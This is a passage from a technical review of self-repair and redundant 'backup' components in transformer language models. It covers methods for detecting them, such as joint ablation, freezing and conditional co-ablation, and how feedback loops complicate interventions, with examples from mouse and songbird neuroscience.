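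**Copy suppression.** *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. If an experimenter removes the heads that were copying the token, head 10.7 suppresses it less, which partly offsets the removal. Copy suppression accounts for 39% of self-repair in one narrow task.

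Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a similar share in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They removed the ten heads that contributed most directly to the correct name on IOI prompts, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of that 0.97, about a third, and normalisation for roughly 0.14. The remaining 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLPs, and is the least understood part because the calculation shows where the response occurs but not what triggers it.

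Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general works like copy suppression. In their view, later components already counteract an earlier signal in the intact model. An ablation leaves them less of that signal to counteract, so compensation doesn't require anything to switch on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking them to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, then measured the contributions of neurons and other directions in later layers. If a part switches on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. The measured contributions instead changed along nearly straight lines. Lines fitted to the contributions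 at three settings predicted those at two more with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Of 81 later directions, 52 reliably moved against the change in the signal and 16 moved with it.

A straight line is weaker evidence against dormant backups than it seems. In the worked example, b = 1 − p when the signal is on, so b rises in a straight line as p falls, even though b is idle in the clean run. The cases differ in the part's contribution in the clean run, which is negative for a part that opposes the signal, zero for an idle backup and positive for an active duplicate. Many of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues studied opposed the verdict in the clean run, which supports their account for those directions. Their account doesn't fit the IOI backups as a group, since their contribution was already positive before it tripled. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions linked to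 words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of opposing parts may be different elsewhere in the network.

### Why training would produce self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. Dropout might still strengthen the effect in models that use it.

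McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would make the ability to recover from such damage useful during training. The ability would otherwise seem wasteful, because a network in ordinary use never has a head removed.

Rushing and Nanda prefer to explain self-repair as a by-product. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer revises. Several heads can make the same revision, and the first to make it also leaves a signal that it has been made. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the revision instead.

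Some evidence supports this hypothesis. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. In GPT-2 medium, they also found a head that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But they noticed no self-repair for previous token heads or induction heads. The hypothesis also does not easily explain circuits whose heads must act in a fixed order across layers, such as those with S-inhibition heads.

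Wang and colleagues add that training is unlikely to preserve two perfectly redundant parts. Heads that look interchangeable on IOI prompts may behave differently on the rest of the training data, and testing only on IOI prompts would miss the difference.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair on the IOI task decreased with model size, whereas an increase would have made ablation less informative in larger models. They compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, and ablated enough heads in each to remove a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding other heads at their clean outputs, as in the last run of the worked example.

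| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and copy suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
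| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the ablation than before it. In the three largest, performance fell by more than half of the contribution that the ablation removed.

Weaker copy suppression explains much of the trend. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, so an ablation could undo a lot of suppression. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they lowered it by only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models first favour the correct name too strongly and then correct this through suppression, while larger models overshoot less.

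The backups also restored less overall, but they were still active. In the largest model, the other attention heads made a net contribution of only 0.07 to the repair, yet holding the main backups at their clean outputs increased the loss by 0.30. At least 90% of the positive response came from a single head in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 34 heads in the largest. The responses of many heads may partly cancel each other, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

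Holding the responses fixed recovered the direct contribution in the worked example, but it doesn't always do so. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the loss with both groups held fixed was twice the contribution removed. Freezing can itself do damage, because later layers still recompute and the frozen outputs come from a run in which nothing was missing.

Gupta and colleagues report the same overall trend in OPT, another model family. The trend may not extend to other behaviours, because all the prompts came from IOI templates. Ahmad and colleagues still found widespread compensation on true-or-false questions in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but did not compare model sizes. None of the models in these studies has more than 12 billion parameters.

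### Whether an idle backup is a component

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the layers that would take over if that layer failed. The question arises most clearly for a backup like b, which contributes nothing until p is removed.

The case against counting b is that it plays no part in what happens. On the clean prompt nothing passes through b, so it is not causally between input and output as the 2021 account requires. A recording would show no activity in b, so b fails CR2*, and the experimenter has no normal activity to match an intervention against. Similarly, nobody would say the second shooter, who only stood by, killed the victim. Rushing and Nanda also caution that a response to ablation could be a side effect of the unnatural state ablation creates, with no role in normal behaviour.

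The case for counting b starts from a broader description of the phenomenon. A hospital's emergency generator is usually idle, but any explanation of how the hospital keeps its lights on during power cuts has to include it. Mackie's condition also counts b, because when p is missing, the signal and b are jointly sufficient for the output, and the signal alone is not. Wang and colleagues' completeness standard also favours including backups. If an experimenter removed the name movers, a circuit without backups would stop working, while the full model's behaviour would barely change.

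The generator comparison is weak because power cuts happen, whereas a language model in normal use never loses a head. The case for counting an idle backup as a causal component is therefore stronger if the primary sometimes falls short on real text and the backup does the work instead. Rushing and Nanda's results suggest this for the IOI heads, because the backup name movers do move names on some ordinary text. A head that is idle on one set of prompts may therefore be active on another.

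Whether a backup counts as a component thus depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. If the behaviour is the intact model's preference for "Mary" on a fixed set of prompts, a backup that is idle on all those prompts is not a component. If the behaviour includes what the model does on a wider range of text, or after damage, the backup may well be a component. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour needs the broader definition, because removing only the three name movers from GPT-2 small leaves about 90% of its preference for the correct name.

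## Methods for finding redundant components

To find a backup, an experimenter has to change the state of the network around it. They can remove the primary component along with the backup, stop the backup from responding, or compare the backup's effect across several network states. The methods differ mainly in how much the experimenter must already know about which components are redundant with one another.

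### Joint ablation

The simplest method is to ablate several components together and check whether the damage exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

It is difficult to choose which set of components to test. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven, the number of primary and backup name movers in the IOI circuit. There are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets in total, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Each set needs its own forward pass on every prompt, so an experimenter could test all the pairs in a model this small but never all the larger sets.

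A good hypothesis about which components are redundant reduces the search to a few runs. Wang and colleagues had already listed the name mover heads and their backups, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* could show the redundancy with three joint ablations.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

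Removing either group of heads alone does slightly less damage than the sum of the heads' individual effects, so two of the three tests show no sign of redundancy. Redundancy appears only when the removed set includes both the heads that normally perform the task and the heads that take over for them.

A set of components can also have a large joint effect without containing the backups. GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name on 71% of prompts after the name movers and their documented backups were removed, but on 18% after the name movers and eight other heads were removed. A refined form of attribution patching had selected those eight heads, none of which is a documented backup. They presumably do other work that the task needs.

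Tomaszewski's predictive model needs only a sample of the pairs, which makes it a compromise between exhaustive search and a hand-made list. The synthetic network had 24 components. Three pairs were redundant, three were synergistic (each member works only if the other does), and two components had an idle duplicate. Each trial used 88 interventions: all 24 single removals, 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and 8 substitutions of one component for another. Each trial also held out one relationship of each kind from the training data.

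The measure was average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the true pairs above all the others. On redundant pairs, the model scored 0.54. Adding up single effects scored 0.011, which is no better than chance because only 3 of the 276 pairs are redundant. At matching components with their idle duplicates, the model scored 0.75 and the additive method 0.06. But on synergistic pairs the model scored only 0.016, and it predicted the correct sign of the interaction in only 18% of cases.

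Missing synergy does less harm to a list of components than missing redundancy, because removing either member of a synergistic pair already damages the output. Missing synergy matters more to someone who wants to know how the components work together. Redundant groups larger than pairs are a harder problem, and this network had none. If any one of three components were enough, removing two would change nothing, so even testing every pair would not reveal the group.

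### Holding later components at their clean values

Joint ablation removes a suspected backup altogether. An experimenter can instead leave it in place and stop it from responding:

1. Run the intact model and save the outputs of the later components.
2. Ablate the primary component, let everything after it recompute, and record the metric.
3. Ablate the primary again, but overwrite the suspected backups with their saved outputs, and record the metric.

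The drop from step 2 to step 3 estimates how much the suspected backups compensated. If the experimenter holds every later component fixed, the drop from the intact run to step 3 is the primary component's direct contribution.

On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, holding the eight backups at their saved outputs tripled the apparent effect of the name movers from 0.28 to 0.85, but this is still only about a third of their direct contribution of 2.52.

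Much of the remaining gap comes from heads on neither list. In the intact model, the other 133 heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.77, but after the removal they raised it by 0.39. This shift of 1.17 is slightly larger than the backups' increase of 1.11. Weaker copy suppression by the negative name movers probably explains some of this shift.

This makes the size of a freezing effect hard to interpret. Freezing the eight heads that attribution patching had picked caused a loss of 1.36, more than twice the 0.57 from freezing the documented backups. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A large loss can mean that the frozen heads were compensating in some way, but not necessarily by taking over the name movers' function. The frozen outputs may also be inconsistent with the rest of the altered run, as noted earlier.

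Freezing everything downstream also hides any component that works through later ones, such as an S-inhibition head.

The method takes little compute. Testing one group takes three runs per prompt, and testing each of the 141 heads other than the name movers separately takes 143. But the experimenter must already know which component to remove.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (the method has the same name as the paper) starts from a known primary set and searches for its backups. For each remaining head, it asks how much more damage the head's removal does once the primary set is gone. Write S for the primary set, u for the candidate, and z for the model's logits, with a subscript showing what the experimenter has removed:

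score(u) = size(z_S − z_S,u) − size(z − z_u)

The first term is the effect of removing u after S has been removed, and the second is the effect of removing u from the intact model. A backup should have a large first term and a small second one. A head whose removal has the same effect in both cases scores about zero, even if that effect is large.

"Size" here is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It is zero if the ablation raises every logit by the same amount, which would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The score can be computed without a correct answer, so it also captures effects that a comparison of two names would miss.

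#### Why the intact model is not enough

A small proof shows why the comparison needs both states. It uses the always-active backup described earlier, for which the output is

y = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is gone, and the backup b is 1 unless the experimenter removes it.

In the intact model q = 1, so the output y stays at 1 whatever the value of b, and any method that scores each component separately gives b the same score as an irrelevant component. After the primary is removed, y = b, so removing b as well lowers y from 1 to 0.

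The change in u's effect on the logits equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link u to members of S. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such terms, and the method measures only their total. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a score of zero does not prove that u and S are independent.

#### Recovery of the known backups

The main test used the eight documented backup heads for the indirect object identification (IOI) task and measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head outside these eight. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

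| Ranking method | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method | Gradients in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removal | Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Co-activation | Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Growth in effect after the removal | 0.941 |
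| Attention to the correct name | Attention patterns in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Ratio of effects | Effect after the removal divided by effect before it | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states helps, since using only the altered model gives 0.758. But the table also shows that the intact model contains more information about backups than the proof might suggest, because the proof covers only scores that treat each component separately. Co-activation, which compares components with one another, does almost as well as conditional co-ablation without removing anything. Attention to the correct name does slightly better, but using it requires knowing what a name mover does.

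These results may overstate the performance of methods that compare the two states, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore built a second list using only the intact model. Its five heads attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little to the output. Three were documented backups. On this list, the paper's method had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation and 0.955 for co-activation.

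Even when a method has a high AUC, researchers still have to check its results for mistakes. Only four of this method's top eight heads were documented backups, and only six of its top 20 were. Some of the others may be backups that nobody had listed.

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. The experimenters generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the change they made to the output, and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40, below chance. Adding one unrelated head to the true set lowered the AUC only to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Removing just one name mover still gave 0.94, so missing some name movers seems to harm the ranking less than including unrelated heads.

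#### Completing the circuit

A further test measured completeness by removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, then comparing the resulting changes in the logit difference. The gap between the two changes was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30.

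Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an even lower figure, 0.18, although just one of the eight heads it selected was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore respond by roughly the right amount without containing the right parts. To check for this, the experimenters removed each selection together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from removing the documented backups instead. The average gap was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for co-activation, so conditional co-ablation came only modestly closer than random heads.

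The experimenters also ran the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. These models have no documented backups, so they took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used the method to choose ten more. They then measured how much removing all fourteen heads reduced the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence.

The damage exceeded that from four induction heads and ten random heads in all eight models, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5. It exceeded the damage from each model's next ten induction heads in five of the eight models. But the best intact-state attribution method had a slightly higher average factor, 6.86 against 6.70. The eight-model test therefore shows that the method finds heads that matter to the behaviour, but gives little reason to think they are backups.

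Freezing provides a more direct check. In eleven of twelve combinations of primary set and prompt format, the method's scores agreed in direction with the compensation that individual heads supplied. The average rank correlation was only 0.12.

For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation needs 284 forward passes per prompt and no gradients. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. The main obstacle is choosing the primary set, which the analyst must supply. In the IOI task, the analyst could start with denoising, which ranks two of the name movers highest. In a less familiar task, a poor choice could produce a convincing ranking of the wrong heads.

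### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

A Shapley value averages a component's effect over every possible state of the others, so it doesn't require a primary set. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Neuroscientists later applied it to experiments that disable brain regions in different combinations, and *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied it to artificial networks.

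To calculate it, start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time. Record how much the metric rises when each component returns. A component's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. With two components, there are only two orders:

| Circuit | Output with A only | Output with B only | Output with both | A's gain if restored first | A's gain if restored second | A's Shapley value |
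|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two independent halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Primary A with idle backup B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

B's value is also 0.5 in every row. Single ablation would give both inputs of the OR gate an effect of zero, so the Shapley value finds redundant components that single ablation misses. The two values also add up to the full output of 1, which single-ablation effects often don't.

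But all four circuits have the same Shapley values, which split the credit equally whether the components replace each other, need each other or work independently. In the last row, the primary accounts for the whole effect in the intact model, yet the idle backup gets half the credit. Averaging can also give a value near zero to a head like name mover 10.0, which raises the metric in some states and lowers it in others.

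An exact calculation for ten heads needs 1,024 runs per prompt, one for each subset. For all 144 heads, it would need about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders, which takes about 143 new runs per order. About half of the runs in each order have more than half of the heads missing, so the average gives a lot of weight to states very unlike the model's normal ones.

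### Choosing sets by removal and recovery

Another approach builds up a set one head at a time and tests the whole set at each step. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score each set both on how much of an effect disappears when they ablate it and on how much of the effect they can reproduce by patching it. If Δ is the difference in the metric between two kinds of prompt, the scores are

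removal = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − shift caused by patching| / |Δ|

Suppose Δ is 2. If ablating the set leaves a difference of 0.5, the removal score is 0.75. If patching shifts the output by 1.6, the recovery score is 0.8. A shift of 3 would overshoot Δ and lower the recovery score to 0.5. Li and colleagues patch in both directions, average the two recovery scores, and then average the result with the removal score.

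Using both removal and recovery scores helps with redundancy. In the OR circuit, ablating A alone does not change the output, so A's removal score is 0. Patching A can switch the output on (a recovery score of 1) but not off (a recovery score of 0). A's combined score is 0.25, and adding B raises it to 1. A search that used only removal would score both A and B at 0, so the scores would provide no basis for starting with either.

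The same arithmetic applies to a primary with an idle backup: the primary scores 0.25 alone, and the pair scores 1. But the search may never test the backup. To save time, Li and colleagues first rank all the heads by how much their direct contribution to the answer differs between the two kinds of prompt. In Pythia-410M, they keep the top 192 of 384 heads, cut these to 48 by testing them one at a time, and then build sets of up to 12. A perfectly idle backup has the same output on both kinds of prompt, so the first cut would probably remove it.

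Each test prompt contained 200 symbols, a mixture of B's and C's, followed by a choice between two unrelated words. Neither word was correct, but the model's preference shifted when the number of B's rose from 50 to 150. The number of heads responsible for this shift depended heavily on the order of the symbols. With the B's first, a single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery. With the C's first, even 12 heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76, missing the 0.85 target for removal. Random sets of heads from the same layers scored at most 0.07 for removal.

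For three of the four symbol orders, the combined search improved recovery by 0.08 to 0.11 but reduced removal by 0.02 to 0.05, compared with choosing heads by sensitivity alone. Ablating eight heads chosen on a yes-or-no version of these artificial prompts also lowered accuracy on a language task about conflicting reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the language task itself.

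Building sets one head at a time can miss the best combination. Li and colleagues checked this by testing every subset of some eight-head pools, and the one-at-a-time search came within 0.043 of the best score. This is reassuring about the final step, but the test did not cover heads that the earlier screening had discarded. The task also has no documented backups, so the experiment cannot show how many redundant heads the method misses.

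### Searching again after deleting the circuit

If a network has a second circuit for the same behaviour, a researcher might find it by deleting the first circuit and repeating the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They studied the models' preference for living or non-living nouns. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing or an event.

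To rank the connections between components, they used a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. For each model, they took the smallest circuit they tested that restored at least 85% of the difference between the prompts. They then deleted its connections, ranked the remaining ones again and tested circuits of many sizes.

| Model | Connections deleted | Faithfulness of first circuit | Best faithfulness after deleting it | Best faithfulness after deleting only its top 20 connections |
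|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

Removing the top 20 connections left almost no faithfulness in any of the models. These connections were unusually important. When Punzo and colleagues instead removed many other groups of 20, each drawn from the next 180 connections, faithfulness stayed at 0.58 or higher.

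Punzo and colleagues conclude only that their method found no strong, compact alternative. They note that a backup might appear only with a different metric or different prompts, or might be spread over too many connections for the search to detect.

The second search could miss redundancy for two other reasons. First, the connection from the input to the first MLP ranks among the most important in these circuits. If every route depends on it, deleting it disables the backups along with the primary components, and the second search will fail even if there is redundancy later in the network. Second, a large first circuit may already include the backups, although deleting only the top 20 connections partly addresses this.

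The faithfulness test may also leave a backup dormant. It starts from the prompt that favours a non-living noun and copies in activations from the other prompt along the chosen connections, so the deleted connections presumably still carry the signal for a non-living noun. A backup that responds only when the primary signal is missing might not respond when that signal is present but wrong.

If the second search had found a faithful circuit, that would have been more informative than these negative results, because it would have shown that the behaviour does not depend on the deleted connections.

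### Assumptions and costs

The methods are used to answer different questions, so the one that takes the least compute can't always replace the others. The table below lists the number of forward passes each method needs per prompt. These counts are for GPT-2 small's attention heads unless another model is listed.

| Method | What the researcher must supply or assume | What it can find | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
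| Joint ablation | A list of suspected components | Whether the group does more damage together than separately | 13 for the 11 IOI heads; over 10,000 for all pairs |
| Sampling pairs | Redundancy that shows up in pairs | Probable redundant pairs, but not reliably synergy | 88 for the synthetic network's 24 components |
| Freezing | A primary set and suspected backups | How much those backups compensate | 3 for one group; 143 to test every head |
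| Conditional co-ablation | A primary set | Heads whose effect grows when the primary set is gone | 284 |
| Shapley values | That an average over many damaged states is meaningful | Redundant components, but not how they are related | About 143 per sampled order |
| Removal and recovery | Two contrasting sets of prompts, and backups that survive the screening | A small set that carries the effect | About 2,800 for Pythia-410M's 384 heads |
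| Search after deletion | A first circuit, and a second route that can work without it | A separate, compact alternative circuit | A second search: a few forward and backward passes, plus one run per circuit size |

The figure for removal and recovery assumes four runs for each set the search tests, with one ablation and one patch on each of the two kinds of prompt. It excludes the initial ranking.

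When a researcher knows at least one primary component, conditional co-ablation is probably the best method to start with, because it searches every head with modest compute. The candidates it finds then need a freezing test to check whether they compensate, and a joint ablation to measure how much of the behaviour depends on them. For an unfamiliar behaviour, researchers can use denoising to look for the first primary component, which takes little compute. The search would still miss a dormant backup if the component it backs up were not in the primary set.

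## Feedback and its effect on interventions

A system has feedback when a part's output later influences that part's own input. For example, if someone opens a window in a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, the temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the room eventually returns to 20°C with the window still open. Anyone who read the thermometer only at the end would conclude that opening the window doesn't cool the room. Interventions on neural networks can mislead in the same way, because a feedback loop keeps responding after the intervention, so the measured effect depends on when the experimenter measures it.

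### Where neural networks have feedback

A single forward pass of a transformer contains no feedback. Layer 10 receives layer 9's output, and nothing layer 10 computes can reach layer 9 until the next pass. Self-repair within a pass consists of later components responding to the loss of an earlier one, so it is not a feedback loop.

Feedback arises when the model generates text. The model appends each new token to the prompt and processes the longer prompt on the next pass, so the last layer's output becomes part of the first layer's input. Recurrent networks also have an internal loop, because they carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Training is a slower loop, in which the weights determine the model's errors and the errors determine how the weights change.

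### A worked example

Suppose that a component d adds to an output y, and that a second component c, the corrector, pushes y back towards zero. At each step t,

y(t) = d(t) + c(t)

c(t + 1) = c(t) − 0.5 × y(t)

All variables start at 0. An experimenter then raises d to 1 and keeps it there. The output y jumps to 1, the corrector c moves to −0.5, and y falls to 0.5. This continues until c settles at −1 and y returns to 0. The table compares this sustained clamp with a brief push, which raises d for only one step, and with a cut loop, in which the experimenter also holds c at 0.

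| Intervention | y at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained clamp: d stays at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Brief push: d is 1 at step 0 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Cut loop: d stays at 1, c stays at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output goes negative after the brief push because the corrector is still offsetting a signal that is no longer there. The effect stays at 1, the amount d adds to the output directly, only when the loop is cut.

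An experimenter who measures only the settled output will find no effect of d with any of the earlier methods. Removing d after the system has settled sends y to −1, but y soon returns to 0. Noising and denoising therefore both give zero, and so does the interaction between them. The OR gate is easier, because denoising finds both of its inputs. The corrector c is also easy to miss, because it is 0 while d is 0, and ablating it then changes nothing. Ablating c has an effect only when d is active, when replacing its value of −1 with 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

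The output returns exactly to zero only because the corrector keeps all of its value from one step to the next. If it kept 90%, the output under a sustained clamp would settle at about 0.17. A small settled effect can therefore come from a weak cause or from a strong cause with a good corrector, and the first few steps after the change distinguish the two.

Clamping can also create states that the loop never reaches on its own. If the experimenter holds the output y at 1, the corrector falls by 0.5 at every step and reaches −5 after ten steps. In normal operation, with d between 0 and 1, the corrector stays between −1 and 0. A result from the clamped system would then fail the Matching condition of the 2021 test.

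Some loops reinforce a change instead of cancelling it. One example is a memory x that is always either −1 or +1. At each step, x becomes +1 if its old value plus any outside input is above zero, and −1 otherwise. If x starts at −1, a brief push of 0.9 has no lasting effect, while a brief push of 1.1 switches it permanently to +1. The long-run effects are 0 and 2, even though the pushes are similar in size.

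### Unrolling the loop

The philosophical remedy is to treat a causal loop as a sequence of events. The same part may then appear at several stages of one process, as the heart does in the circulation of the blood. Craver and colleagues take this view, and they refer to work by the philosopher Alexander Gebharter on how to apply it. They replaced the diagram of a mechanism from Craver's 2007 book partly because its two-way arrows seem to run backwards as well as forwards in time.

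In the worked example, unrolling gives a separate variable for each component at each step. The output y(0) influences c(1), which influences y(1), which influences c(2). No variable influences itself, so the ordinary definition of an ideal intervention applies again. The effect of d(0) is 1 on y(0), −0.5 on y(1) and −0.25 on y(2). Under the sustained clamp, the output at step 2 is therefore 0.25, the sum of 1 from d(2), −0.5 from d(1) and −0.25 from d(0).

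One drawback is the number of variables. A recurrent network with three layers that updates each of them three times per move has 450 layer states over 50 moves. The researcher must then decide whether the layer itself has to matter at every step, at most steps, or just once to count as a component. Craver and colleagues' account deals only with particular events, so it doesn't answer this question.

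Claims about the settled state need separate treatment from claims about individual steps. For example, "the output returns to zero whatever the value of d" follows from solving the equations for the state in which nothing changes. In that state c is constant, which is possible only if y = 0, and this requires c = −d. An experimenter who can't write down the equations has to run the system until it stops changing, but some loops never settle.

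Unrolling is exact for artificial networks because the architecture defines the time steps. In a brain, time is continuous and signals take different routes at different speeds, so the experimenter has to choose how finely to divide time.

### Silencing one side or both in mice

Neuroscientists face this problem whenever they briefly silence part of a brain. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied how mice hold a decision in memory. A mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks left or right to report it. During the wait, many neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) fire at different rates depending on which way the mouse is about to lick, a difference called selectivity. Each hemisphere has an ALM, and a thick bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two sides.

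Hu and colleagues describe three ways the brain could maintain this activity. Each hemisphere might sustain its activity independently, each might depend on the other, or both might hold the same information and be able to restore it to each other. Recording alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because activity in the two hemispheres matches in all three cases.

The experimenters used light to silence ALM briefly during the wait, on one side or on both. The network quickly restored the activity that drives the coming movement after one-sided silencing, but selectivity did not return after two-sided silencing. In another group of mice, the experimenters cut the corpus callosum and found that each hemisphere could still maintain the activity by itself. Li and colleagues released data from 91 recording sessions in 19 mice, seven of which had the cut.

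One-sided silencing briefly disturbs one side while leaving the loop intact. The quick recovery shows that something outside the silenced area held a copy of the decision. Two-sided silencing removes both copies. The cut isolates each side, much as holding c at 0 isolates d. An experimenter who silenced only one side and measured only at the end of the wait would have found little effect and might have concluded that this side did not matter.

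A brief disturbance to one area can also have a lasting effect. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* proposes a general rule for interpreting the response. If activity recovers quickly, other areas probably hold the same information. If the whole network stays biased, the disturbed area probably controls the decision. The study reports a persistent bias after brief interventions on the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that exchanges signals with ALM.

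The effect of silencing one hemisphere varied between mice. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one of them, in 135 sessions with 39 mice. In many mice, each side kept its selectivity while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side also abolished selectivity on the right, while silencing the right side barely affected the left. In these mice, selectivity did not recover after the left side was silenced.

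The task partly determined which hemisphere drove the other. The mice normally felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When the experimenters trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left instead.

Some sessions recovered almost fully after one-sided silencing and others hardly at all, a difference that the averages hide. Across 79 sessions, mean selectivity at the end of the wait was 2.24 spikes per second after silencing and 2.87 without it, and the mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials instead of 83.9%. The best predictor of recovery was how much selectivity the undisturbed side had kept during the silencing. Chen and colleagues argue that the connection between the hemispheres must change strength with the state of the network, because a connection that was always strong would spread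 the disturbance and one that was always weak could not repair it.

Recovery may also be selective. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models movement planning as a control problem, in which a loop through the thalamus removes errors in cortical activity before the movement starts. One simulation silenced the cortex for 400 milliseconds by exciting 60% of its inhibitory neurons. The model predicts that activity recovers along the directions that will affect the coming movement, but need not recover along the others. If it does not, an experimenter who compared all the activity before and after would see a lasting change even though the behaviour was back to normal.

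### Sudden silencing and permanent damage in songbirds

The corrector in the worked example acts within a few steps, but in the zebra finch case that Hu and colleagues use as a warning, correction takes hours or days. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a small brain region that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is essential for song and controls its timing.

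The experimenters first destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds did not sing on the first day, and when they started again on the second, their songs closely resembled the old ones. In five other birds, the experimenters silenced Nif temporarily with a drug. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not caused the change by leaking into HVC.

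To see what happened on the missing first day, the experimenters recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. They analysed the four of eleven birds in which this lesion destroyed more than 80% of Nif. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, then recovered over several hours. Some songs were badly degraded on the first day, but by the second day the song was reliably normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its pattern before the lesion by no more than ordinary drift in the recordings.

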